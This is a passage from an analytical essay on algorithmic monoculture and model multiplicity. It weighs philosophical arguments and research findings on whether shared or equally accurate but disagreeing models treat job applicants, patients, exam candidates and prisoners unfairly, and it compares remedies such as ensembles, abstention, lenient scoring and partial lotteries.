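Someone who calls a lender's decision arbitrary most plausibly means that it was unreasonable, and must then say whose interests it should have served. If the lender has a duty to act for society or for the borrower, it does wrong by neglecting that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing to the complaint. If the lender has no such duty, a reasonable decision serves the lender's own aims, and an arbitrary one serves them badly.

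A single mistake doesn't prove that a lender's rule is arbitrary in this sense, because any rule for choosing borrowers will turn down some people who would have repaid. A rejected borrower has to show that another rule would have done better over all applicants, and that the lender had evidence of this when it chose. Even then, Creel and Hellman don't think the lender has wronged her, because nobody has a general duty to others to pursue their own profit efficiently. The same goes for a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. A manager who rejects people because of their race does wrong them, whether or not the rule is efficient.

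An applicant might instead complain that the employer failed to treat like cases alike, but people are alike only with respect to a purpose. A short woman and a tall man who make widgets equally well are alike for the purpose of staffing a widget factory, but not a men's basketball team. If the factory's software picks only one of them, the complaint amounts to saying that the software serves the factory's purpose less well than it could, and Creel and Hellman have already dismissed that complaint.

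### Rejection by a whole sector

The rejection matters more if other employers repeat it. In one of Creel and Hellman's examples, a set of records includes only a few graduates of Williams College, all of whom happen to have been terrible employees. Software that learns from these records gives later graduates of the college lower scores. A single employer using it would be like the manager with the shoelaces, but if most employers use it, a good candidate from Williams has hardly anywhere left to apply. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not help her if its rivals train on the same records.

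Creel and Hellman list philosophers whose theories would condemn this exclusion, but they don't defend a single account of why it is wrong. Their list includes Joseph Raz, who holds that a free life requires a range of options, and John Rawls, who gives priority to the worst off. The harm is greater when more employers use the software and when the opportunity matters more.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that members of a just society must be able to deal with one another as equals. Employers may rank applicants, and employers in one field may often agree. But if a single ranking decides who works at all, the people at the bottom can't choose an occupation or win recognition for what they contribute. On this account, missing out on one job is not a harm, but being shut out of every job is a serious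 one. The paper allows that being shut out of most jobs may be enough, and accepts that some people must go without when applicants outnumber jobs.

Arbitrariness matters here only indirectly, because exclusion this severe needs a justification. A rule that picks good employees provides some justification, though perhaps not enough, while a rule based on an accident in the data provides none.

The clerk's case falls between these two. Each employer can justify using an accurate model. But if another model is equally accurate and would accept her, the employers have no justification for all using the one that rejects her. Creel and Hellman make a similar point about credit scores. They cite a finding that 29 per cent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three American credit bureaus, and note that there is no good reason to let one of these scores dominate the market.

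Creel has since developed the argument in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan summarise. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that principles for living together must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject a system of shared screening if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce such exclusion without simply moving it to other people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

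### Patients and exam candidates

Creel and Hellman limit their argument about single decisions to fields without specific criteria. Employers may decide what makes a good clerk, but doctors can't choose what counts as pneumonia, and examiners have to apply the marking scheme. Creel and Hellman name criminal justice as an exception, because the stakes create a duty to be accurate, but they don't say how their argument would apply to a diagnosis or an exam mark.

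A hospital has a duty to act in its patients' interest, a duty that Creel and Hellman doubt lenders have toward the people they decide about. Suppose a hospital's model clears a patient's scan, but half of the equally accurate versions it could have trained would have flagged it. The hospital had no reason to prefer another version, but a doctor who knew about the even split would probably order another test, because the models cannot settle her case. The hospital may therefore wrong the patient by never checking whether its models agree, even if nobody else is affected. The duty to check is stronger where checking takes little compute, as it does for the small image networks that Lockfisch and colleagues retrained 50 times.

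When an exam board publishes criteria and candidates prepare for them, Creel and Hellman's reasoning may give those candidates a claim to be graded by them. In the Belgian entrance exam that Schaus and Ronval regraded, 23 candidates passed the geometry paper in some runs and failed it in others with the same answers. Creel and Hellman expect software to give the same result for the same input, but they also say that a rule with a random element is still a rule. That may satisfy an applicant who loses a fair lottery among equals, but it would not satisfy a candidate whose answers either meet the published criteria or don't. Because human marking varies too, the board can promise only reasonable care, which could include rerunning the software on scripts near the pass mark.

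Patients can also face repeated errors. Creel and Hellman cite a survey of deep-learning systems for clinical use, which found that the patient data came disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. A patient elsewhere who seeks a second opinion may get it from another company's model trained on data from the same hospitals.

### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the claim that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. They imagine firms that hire in turn, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm may still hire someone the first passed over, because the first firm's top choice is no longer available. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

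Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same ranking, C misses out when she comes third, which happens in two of the six possible rankings.

With separate rankings, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. C misses out if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Firm 1 puts A first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 puts B above C in three of its six, so this happens in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C also misses out in the six pairs where Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. If every ranking is equally likely, her risk is 12 in 36, or one third, the same as with a shared ranking.

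Separate algorithms can exclude a whole group without all 90 placing it in the bottom ten, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If 90 firms each put a different person first, someone whom all 90 rank second gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan show that whether separate algorithms protect groups better than a shared one depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a whole group, and separate ones may not. If no available algorithm does, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones still might.

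This reply concerns the condition in Creel's contractualist argument. If the number of jobs is fixed, an alternative can change who goes without one but cannot reduce the number of people who do.

Creel could answer that screening also distributes human attention, which more people could share. She says that an applicant has had a chance only if the software's score guarantees that a person will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team never had a chance of winning the championship because it missed the playoffs. They accept that getting past screening can bring confidence or interview practice, and may even be good in itself, but they think it usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job.

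The playoffs comparison suits an applicant who had a fair opportunity to do well in the screening. It suits the clerk less well, because she could not influence the seed and had a chance only in the sense that nobody knew the result beforehand.

The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied recommended everyone above a fixed score, so recommending one applicant did not keep another from being recommended. But recruiters could not have read every application, so giving some applicants more attention would have meant giving others less.

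### Whether chances matter

Fairness might require giving everyone a chance even when somebody has to miss out. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it, for example because of her need or merit. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are equal in every relevant way. Whoever gets it, the other's claim remains unmet, but a lottery at least acknowledges that claim by giving both patients a chance.

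Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves no chance at all. He therefore proposes a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of her claim. If survival is the only thing that counts, two patients with a 51 and a 49 per cent chance of surviving with the kidney would have a 51 and a 49 per cent chance of winning it.

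The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a terrible result. If two patients had survival rates of 99 and 1 per cent, the second would win the kidney about once in 100 lotteries, which would be very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery that leaves out the strongest and weakest claims. With four places, for example, the two strongest applicants get places outright, the next four enter a weighted lottery for the other two, and the rest are turned down.

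They also argue for lotteries from uncertainty. A hospital or employer never observes the strength of a person's claim, only an estimate from data, and another equally accurate model might have estimated it differently. Always choosing the person with the highest estimate treats a guess as a fact, and the same people lose every time the guess is wrong. The uncertainty also means that a lottery gives up less accuracy than it seems to.

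Hedden and Raghavan question the link between chances and shared algorithms. If separate algorithms are all deterministic and the firms hire in a fixed order, the result is settled in advance and no one has a real chance, whereas a shared algorithm can include randomness. They also doubt Broome's step from equal to unequal claims, for which he gives no argument. When claims are unequal, fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

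Hedden and Raghavan argue that even if Broome is right, separate algorithms may be further from the ideal than a shared one. Suppose fairness requires a 90 per cent chance for one candidate and 10 per cent for another. A shared algorithm that always picks the first candidate gives them 100 and 0, while separate algorithms that amount to a coin toss give them 50 and 50. The shared algorithm is closer to the ideal, although it gives the second candidate no chance. They compare it to soup kitchens, which a perfectly just society wouldn't need but an unjust one should keep open.

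This answer works when one candidate is clearly better. For two candidates on either side of a cut-off, the ideal chances of selection might be 51 and 49 per cent, so a coin toss is much closer to the ideal than certainty is. Borderline cases are also where a random seed most often decides the result, so Hedden and Raghavan's point gives little support to a shared algorithm there.

### The same people every year

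An unlucky result is easier to bear if it lasts only a year. Suppose two equally good applicants compete for one job that opens every year. If a new lottery decides each year, both will probably get the job eventually, but if a shared algorithm never changes its ranking, the same applicant will be rejected every time.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that no decent algorithm would keep its rankings unchanged, because people gain qualifications and experience. They also show that separate algorithms can repeatedly exclude someone even when rankings do change. In the first year, Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its favourite, and B gets no job. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and B, still second on both lists, again gets no job. If the firms share a ranking, any change in who comes last changes who goes without a job.

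The reply assumes that the rejected person can change the facts the algorithm uses. Hedden and Raghavan give recent job performance as an example, but someone without a job can't improve hers. This is a case of what Jain and colleagues call patterned inequality, in which winning once makes a person more likely to win again. In medicine, patients who had good care in the past can get priority for scarce treatment because they are healthier. In Jain and colleagues' model, lotteries reduce the number of people who always lose if winning improves later claims enough. It is unsettled whether shared or separate hiring algorithms are worse for people over several years. Hedden and Raghavan say it is far from clear that separate ones would spread the losses more evenly.

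### What several judgements add

Hedden and Raghavan are more receptive to an argument about information. If each firm judges applicants for itself, the firms together have more information to draw on than a single algorithm would, and they may hire better people.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking of candidates or a more accurate one that both can buy. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by buying the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their own.

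An example with three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to any firm, shows how this happens. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. In this example, each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the shared one, so the shared ranking is more accurate.

| | Both firms use their own ranking | Both use the shared ranking |
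|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ranking puts the best candidate first | 57% | 60% |
| Chance that the best candidate gets no job | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| Average total value of the two people hired | 4.48 | 4.47 |

The firm that hires second can correct the first firm's mistake if it uses its own ranking, but it repeats the mistake if the two firms share one. The best candidate is therefore slightly more likely to go without a job under the shared ranking, even though that ranking is more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan note that the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem are also modest.

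The advantage of separate judgements can be much larger in a big market. In Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), many firms compete for a larger number of applicants, and each firm's score for an applicant is her true value plus a random error. With separate scores, an applicant gets a job if her highest score passes the common cut-off. As the number of firms grows, the firms together come to hire only the best applicants. With a shared score, one unlucky error lowers an applicant's score at every firm.

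The result depends on large errors being rare. If they are common enough, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck, and separate scores work no better than random selection. A shared score also benefits successful applicants, as in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, and here all of them get their first choice.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms have an advantage over a shared one of similar quality, but give two reasons why it may be smaller in practice. Separate algorithms make some of the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found for language models, and a single algorithm could combine many judgements. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 candidates, a shared average of all the firms' scores produced the best hires. Separate scores did almost as well, and an ordinary shared score did somewhat worse. They doubt that such an average is always practical,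 since building it could mean asking every hiring manager for the opinion that the software was supposed to replace.

Hedden and Raghavan find another argument about information more compelling. Someone who is underrated because of an early error may never get the chance to prove it wrong, and if everyone uses the same algorithm, nobody else will try her either. They prove a version of this for a simple case in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn only from the one they pick. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to find the better option than one group that shares everything it learns. The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same person and have to try others. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms still did better than a shared one, although a shared algorithm that pooled everyone's initial information chose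 better workers than either.

The information argument concerns individuals as well as employers' profits. If separate judgements pick better people, fewer good applicants lose out because of someone else's error, even though the number of people without work stays the same. Creel and Hellman's complaint of arbitrariness had no moral force against one employer with a poor rule, but it has more against a sector that could judge people better at little cost.

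### Where places are not rationed

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply assumes that firms fill every job no matter how they select people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) examines what happens if each firm can interview only a limited number of people. Suppose two firms can interview one person each, and the two best applicants have an 80 and a 70 per cent chance of passing. The firms hire 0.8 people on average if both interview the first applicant and would reach the same verdict, but 1.5 if they each interview a different one.

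The loss can be far greater when there are many firms and each conducts few interviews. Firms could avoid it by interviewing applicants whom others overlook, but Baek and colleagues show that a firm can't easily learn from its own records how many competitors are interviewing the same person. They recommend that hiring platforms reveal this number. Firms would also avoid the loss if they kept interviewing until every job was filled, but they would have to conduct many more interviews.

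Baek and colleagues assume a shared algorithm throughout, so they don't measure how many people would find work with separate ones, but separate algorithms would probably spread interviews more widely. Hedden and Raghavan mention congestion, in which firms pursue the same applicants, as a small caveat. Its size in practice depends on how often firms leave jobs unfilled as a result.

Their larger concession is that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would be more likely to find work with separate algorithms than with a shared one. They set this case aside because it implies that using separate algorithms would create jobs. They also agree that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people where one person can win several prizes, as with film awards. They leave medicine for future work.

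Unlike a job offer, a pass in an exam with a fixed pass mark or a referral to a specialist doesn't generally take a place from someone else. Suppose a clinic's model misses 20 per cent of the patients who need a referral. If they all seek a second opinion from a clinic that uses the same model, 20 per cent still go without a referral. If the second clinic's model also misses 20 per cent but makes independent mistakes, only 4 per cent go without.

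Separate models have a drawback here too. If each wrongly refers 10 per cent of healthy people, two independent models together refer 19 per cent. For a serious, treatable illness, finding more cases is usually worth some unnecessary tests, but for a minor one it may not be. The benefit is also smaller if the models make similar mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues' chest X-ray models mostly did, so a second opinion from another such model would help few patients.

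Some medical and educational decisions ration places, just as employers ration jobs. A care-management programme may have only 200 places, and a university may admit a fixed number of students. Hedden and Raghavan's reply applies to these decisions, and so does the case for a partial lottery among borderline candidates. But Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court has to judge each defendant separately, not in comparison with others. The same reason counts against using a lottery to decide whether a scan shows a tumour or a student has met the pass mark. When equally accurate models disagree about such a patient or student, fairness requires someone to look at the case again.

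## Tests of remedies, and how people judge them

Most remedies begin with training several equally good models. A hospital that trains only one does not find out where such models would disagree, so its doctors do not know which scans to look at again. The remedies differ in what the institution does when the models' results conflict.

### Averaging the scores

Averaging several models' scores gives a steadier result, because one model's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate. If independently trained models' scores for a person have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *m* models' scores has a standard deviation of σ/√*m*, so averaging 25 models cuts it to a fifth.

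Long and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same kind. If two institutions each train *m* models by the same method and average them with equal weights, the probability that their averages for one person differ by ν or more is at most

4 × exp(−ν²*m*/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, but it is high when *m* is small. To be 95 per cent sure that the two averages for one person lie within 0.1 of each other, each institution would need about 880 models. To be equally sure of this for 1,000 people at once, each would need about 2,260.

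Far fewer models were enough in practice. Long and colleagues started with models whose scores for students had become much more variable after a fairness correction. They built ten ensembles of each size, from 1 to 30 models, and measured how much each student's score varied across the ten. On the Brazilian exam, ensembles of 30 models made the most variable scores as steady as those of the uncorrected models, and on the American data 17 models were enough. The gap in error rates between racial groups stayed small, although the researchers can't prove that averaging always keeps it small. The uncorrected models' scores also varied somewhat, so averaging removed only the variation that the correction had added.

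Averaging weakens the first link, from an irrelevant choice to a different output, but does little for people close to the cut-off. Suppose an institution takes a majority vote of 31 models. If 70 per cent of the possible models accept an applicant, two single models disagree about her 42 per cent of the time, while two such votes disagree only 2 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent accept her, the figures are 48 and 22 per cent. If the models split evenly, two votes disagree half the time, as do two single models.

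In practice, ensembles are often small because of computing costs, response times and licence fees. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) argues that some people will therefore always get inconsistent results, and that institutions need a measure that identifies them.

The alternative is to change the models until they agree. Haghighat and colleagues compared averaging with their own method, which corrects pairs of models against recorded outcomes. On two datasets, their method reduced disagreement between pairs by 91 and 96 per cent and was 1.0 and 2.6 per cent more accurate than averaging. Choosing a model at random did 1.2 and 4.2 per cent worse than averaging.

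### Answering only when the models agree

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter rule on their medical images. An ensemble of two, five or ten models gives a diagnosis only if all its members agree, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor.

One of the breast ultrasound models chooses between two diagnoses. For every 1,000 patients, each version of the model misdiagnoses 115 on average, and two versions disagree on 106. Exactly one version is wrong in each disagreement, so the disagreements account for 106 of the two versions' 230 mistakes. The other 124 mistakes come from 62 patients whom both versions misdiagnose. If the hospital refers all 106 disputed cases, the software diagnoses the remaining 894 patients and gets 62 of them wrong.

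| Rule | Patients sent to a doctor | Patients the software gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 0 | 115 |
| Two models must agree | 106 | 62 |
| Ten models must agree | about 250 to 380 | at most 62 |

The last row is a range because the published figures give the average disagreement, not how it is spread across the disputed scans. Going from two models to ten adds at least 140 referrals and prevents at most 62 more mistakes. The number of models to use therefore depends on how many extra scans the hospital's doctors can read.

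The rule does little about mistakes that models share. On the chest X-rays, versions of a model are mostly wrong on the same cases, so referring the cases they disagree on would catch about 14 mistakes per 1,000 cases and miss at least 150.

Lockfisch and colleagues also checked how often two separately built systems agree. For the abdominal scans, agreement rose from about 96 per cent with single models to nearly 98 per cent with ensembles of ten. For breast ultrasounds, agreement fell with two of the four architectures, in one case from 89 to 87 per cent. They consider the ensemble figures conservative, because they can't assess agreement on a patient whom the other ensemble would refer.

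The referral can itself be arbitrary. If 6 of 50 possible versions of a model give a different result from the rest on a scan, ten versions drawn at random would all agree about a quarter of the time, so whether a doctor looks at the scan depends on the random seeds. Still, an unnecessary referral usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

When a model abstains, a person decides the disputed cases, so the problem moves from the first link to the second. Lee and colleagues point out that research on conflicting models generally doesn't examine how the conflict affects human decisions, and Lockfisch and colleagues' study doesn't either. In hiring, referring an application to a recruiter amounts to rejecting it if no recruiter has time to read it.

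### Giving people their most favourable score

An institution can also settle a conflict between models in the person's favour. Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of their 78 models produces, so a prisoner counts as unlikely to reoffend if at least one model rates them so. They tested the rule on the 1,881 people released in 2019, about 545 of whom reoffended. The table converts their error rates into numbers of people.

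| Who sets the score | Wrongly rated likely to reoffend | Reoffenders rated unlikely to |
|---|---|---|
| The system in use in Catalonia | 69 | 460 |
| One new model | 574 | 93 |
| The lowest of 78 new models | 371 | 170 |

Compared with one new model, the rule spares about 200 people an undeserved bad rating and misses 77 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that these extra misses harm public safety, but note that the current system misses far more reoffenders.

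They defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Spanish law calls for a "probability judgment" from prison staff about a person's future behaviour, so it allows for uncertainty in the assessment. Prisoners usually can't see the scoring formula, so they can't show that another one would have treated them better. The rule automatically gives them what a successful appeal would have. Each score also comes from one simple formula, which staff can explain more easily than an average of many models.

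The rule was slightly more accurate than averaging the models or choosing one at random, when accuracy gives equal weight to reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Part of this advantage comes from the training records, which left out people released from 2015 to 2018 who had not reoffended. About 55 per cent of those in the records had reoffended, compared with 29 per cent in the test group, so the models probably overestimated risk and the lenient rule corrected for it. Singh and Castillo reply that any model predicting reoffending faces this gap, because nobody can confirm that a person has not reoffended until five years have passed. In a field without the gap, the rule might lose accuracy.

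Its leniency also depends on how many models the developer builds. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so a developer who built 500 models instead of 78 would probably rate more people as safe.

When places are scarce, the rule can favour the wrong people. Among the five applicants for the clerk's job in the earlier table, the best scores are 0.95 for Ana, 0.80 for Carla, 0.70 for Dan, 0.52 for Ben and 0.10 for Eva. With a cut-off of 0.50, the employer would interview four people, including Carla and Dan, who would do the job badly. With only two interviews to offer, it would pick Ana and Carla. Carla would get her interview because of one model's high score, and Ben, who would do the job well, would miss out because his scores hardly vary. Averaging the four scores would select Ana and Ben. Singh and Castillo confine their argument to punitive decisions, where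 a lenient score for one person takes nothing from anyone else.

### A lottery near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues propose allocating scarce places by partial lottery, and they draw the moral justification for it from Broome. Suppose ten people apply for three interviews, with scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.52, 0.48, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The highest scorer gets an interview outright. The next four enter a draw for the other two, weighted by score.

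| Applicant | Score | Interviewed under a strict ranking | Chance of an interview with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | yes | 100% |
| Second | 0.60 | yes | 58% |
| Third | 0.52 | yes | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.48 | no | 49% |
| Fifth | 0.40 | no | 42% |
| Sixth to tenth | 0.30 to 0.10 | no | 0% |

The four scores add up to 2.00, so the second applicant's chance in the first draw is 0.60/2.00, or 30 per cent. If she wins, the employer draws again among the other three, whose scores add up to 1.40, and the third applicant's chance is 0.52/1.40, or 37 per cent. The last column combines the two draws.

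The lottery acts on the third link, from one rejection to repeated exclusion. Suppose five employers each interview three of the same ten applicants and use the same scores. Under a strict ranking, the fourth-ranked applicant never gets an interview. If each employer holds its own draw, her chance of missing all five interviews is 3.5 per cent. The third-ranked applicant, who would have had five interviews under the strict ranking, now has a 2.6 per cent chance of getting none. This works only if the employers draw separately. If one vendor drew once for all five, the fourth-ranked applicant would have a 51 per cent chance of missing every interview.

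Jain and colleagues simulated decision-makers choosing from the same 1,000 people. Each could select a quarter of them and used slightly different estimates of their merits. Filling half of the places outright and the rest by lottery lowered the expected success rate of those selected by about 2 per cent. With at least three decision-makers, it also reduced systemic rejection by more than 20 per cent.

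They also tested lotteries on Swiss records from 2003, aiming to help the quarter of jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed for a year. When people were chosen strictly by predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those selected stayed unemployed that long. Filling half of the places by a lottery among people near the cut-off lowered the figure by only 0.8 per cent.

Another version limits the lottery to people about whom models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. People selected by only some of the models entered a draw, weighted by the share of models that selected them. With random forests, the lottery filled 32 per cent of the places and lowered the success rate only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. With single decision trees and places for just a tenth of the people, it filled 97 per cent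 of the places and lowered the rate from 69.5 to 64.6 per cent. This kind of lottery lowers the success rate more when models disagree more.

Jain and colleagues note that some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and that a lottery has been used to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments.

### Repeated runs, fixed versions and published instability

A school or employer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can run the model several times and average the scores. In the CV test described earlier, GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and averaging seven runs would cut this to 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, an applicant whose usual score is five points above a fixed cut-off would fall below it in 11 per cent of single runs but in fewer than one in 1,000 averages. Shortlists would improve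 much less. If two applicants' usual scores are one point apart, the weaker would still finish ahead 32 per cent of the time, down from 43 per cent with single runs. Averaging seven runs also costs seven times as much as one run and doesn't correct any consistent misreading of a CV.

Keeping the same model version prevents jumps in marks like those in the Brazilian essay audit, but it also keeps that version's mistakes, and the provider may withdraw the version anyway. Singh and Castillo describe a drawback of updating for prisoners. If the new model gives less weight to something a prisoner has worked on, such as education, his progress may not lower his score at the next assessment.

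Developers could also publish instability figures. Long and colleagues want developers to consider arbitrariness alongside accuracy and group fairness. A hospital buying the breast ultrasound model would then see how often retraining changes a diagnosis as well as how often the model errs. Publishing the figures would not change anyone's result, but it would give the buyer a reason to ask for one of the other remedies.

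### Stable answers and repeated rejection

Making decisions steadier can make repeated rejections more likely. The table gives the chance that an applicant is rejected by all ten employers she applies to. In the first case, each employer trains one model. In the second, each employer trains its own 31 models and takes a majority vote. In the third, all ten employers use the majority vote of the same 31 models.

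| Share of possible models that accept her | Ten separate models | Ten separate votes | One shared vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | almost 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 25% | 87% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 91% | 99% |

The shared vote removes all variation between employers and between runs. Like a single shared model, it is the most likely of the three to result in every employer rejecting the same person.

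Employers that share nothing can still exclude the same people. An applicant whom 40 per cent of models accept can expect about four acceptances from ten employers that each use a separate model. If each employer instead takes a majority vote of several models to average out their arbitrary differences, she has a one in four chance of no acceptances, because every employer's vote moves towards the same majority. Voting helps people whom more than half of the models accept, at the expense of those whom fewer than half accept.

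Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the majority is right. If 60 per cent of models reject an applicant because she lacks a necessary skill, majority voting gives the right answer more reliably than a single model does. If they reject her because of a shared error, voting repeats that error wherever it is used. Her exclusion then no longer depends on a random seed, but she is no better off.

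The choice also depends on how many decision-makers a person can turn to. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that conflicting predictions can sometimes be useful because they prevent systemic exclusion, but see them as a serious risk in medicine. A steady ensemble that refers disputed cases suits a patient who relies on one hospital, while variety among models gives a job applicant a second chance elsewhere. That variety may be limited in hiring. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue.

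Employers can keep some variety without giving up accuracy if they share one accurate, steady score and each hold a separate lottery near the cut-off, as the five employers in the lottery example did. So far only calculations and simulations support this combination.

### What the public thinks is fair

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed people who might be affected by such decisions. The 358 participants were American adults recruited online. Each read about one of eight uses of AI: offering a preventive care plan, putting employees on probation, detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits, upgrading airline passengers, rebooking passengers from full flights, giving customers early access to an app, and deleting fake reviews.

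Respondents first learned that two AI systems can perform equally well but make different mistakes. They rated the fairness of the system in their scenario, learned that an equally good system would decide some cases differently, and rated it again. They then chose between two ways to settle such disagreements, eight times in all. Some options had a small drawback, such as a 15-minute longer wait for the doctor. The table shows how often respondents chose each option when it was offered. An option that people neither liked nor disliked would be chosen about 50 per cent of the time.

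| When the two systems disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the person the good outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the original system's answer | about 42% |
| Give the person the bad outcome | about 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

Learning about the disagreement did not change the overall fairness ratings. People became less confident that the system would make good and fair decisions and more comfortable with an institution using it, but each shift was only about an eighth of a point on a seven-point scale. Meyer and colleagues suggest that researchers may have overstated the problem, that respondents may not have fully grasped it, or that the survey may have missed their real views. Nobody told respondents that their own result depended on which system the institution picked, and knowing this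 might have changed their minds.

Respondents objected to the usual practice of training one model and ignoring the alternatives. They liked random choice even less, although the two are much the same for someone who meets a system once, since chance decides the result either way. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people value the predictability of a fixed system or imagine dealing with it repeatedly. When respondents could suggest their own solution before seeing the options, only 10 of the 358 proposed random choice, and half of those were thinking of seat upgrades, according to the paper's appendix. Human judgement came up in 244 answers.

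The survey tested something cruder than Jain and colleagues' lotteries, so its result may not be a rejection of them. Its random option picked an outcome by chance, without weights and without reserving places for the strongest candidates. Most of the scenarios also did not involve a fixed number of places, the situation in which Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries. Neither resume screening nor college admissions was among the eight scenarios, so the survey can't show whether applicants would accept a lottery for the last few interviews.

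The preference for human experts was strongest in high-stakes scenarios. For tumour detection, the care plan and job probation, the extra cost had no clear effect on people's choices. Meyer and colleagues doubt that institutions could send every disputed case to a person, and suggest first using ensembles to reduce the number of such cases. But they point out that an ensemble can hide disagreement between the models and so make a decision harder to challenge. Lockfisch and colleagues' rule of referring every case on which the models differ avoids this problem. It gives respondents most of what they asked for, provided the experts are more reliable than the models.

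Respondents were also less generous than Singh and Castillo, who would give people the benefit of the doubt when a decision punishes them. They favoured the good outcome more strongly when the system gave rewards, and the bad outcome more strongly when it imposed penalties. None of the penalties was a prison sentence, and respondents may have been thinking of tax cheats and fake reviewers. Still, an institution that used the most favourable score for punitive decisions could not assume the public would see that as the fair choice.
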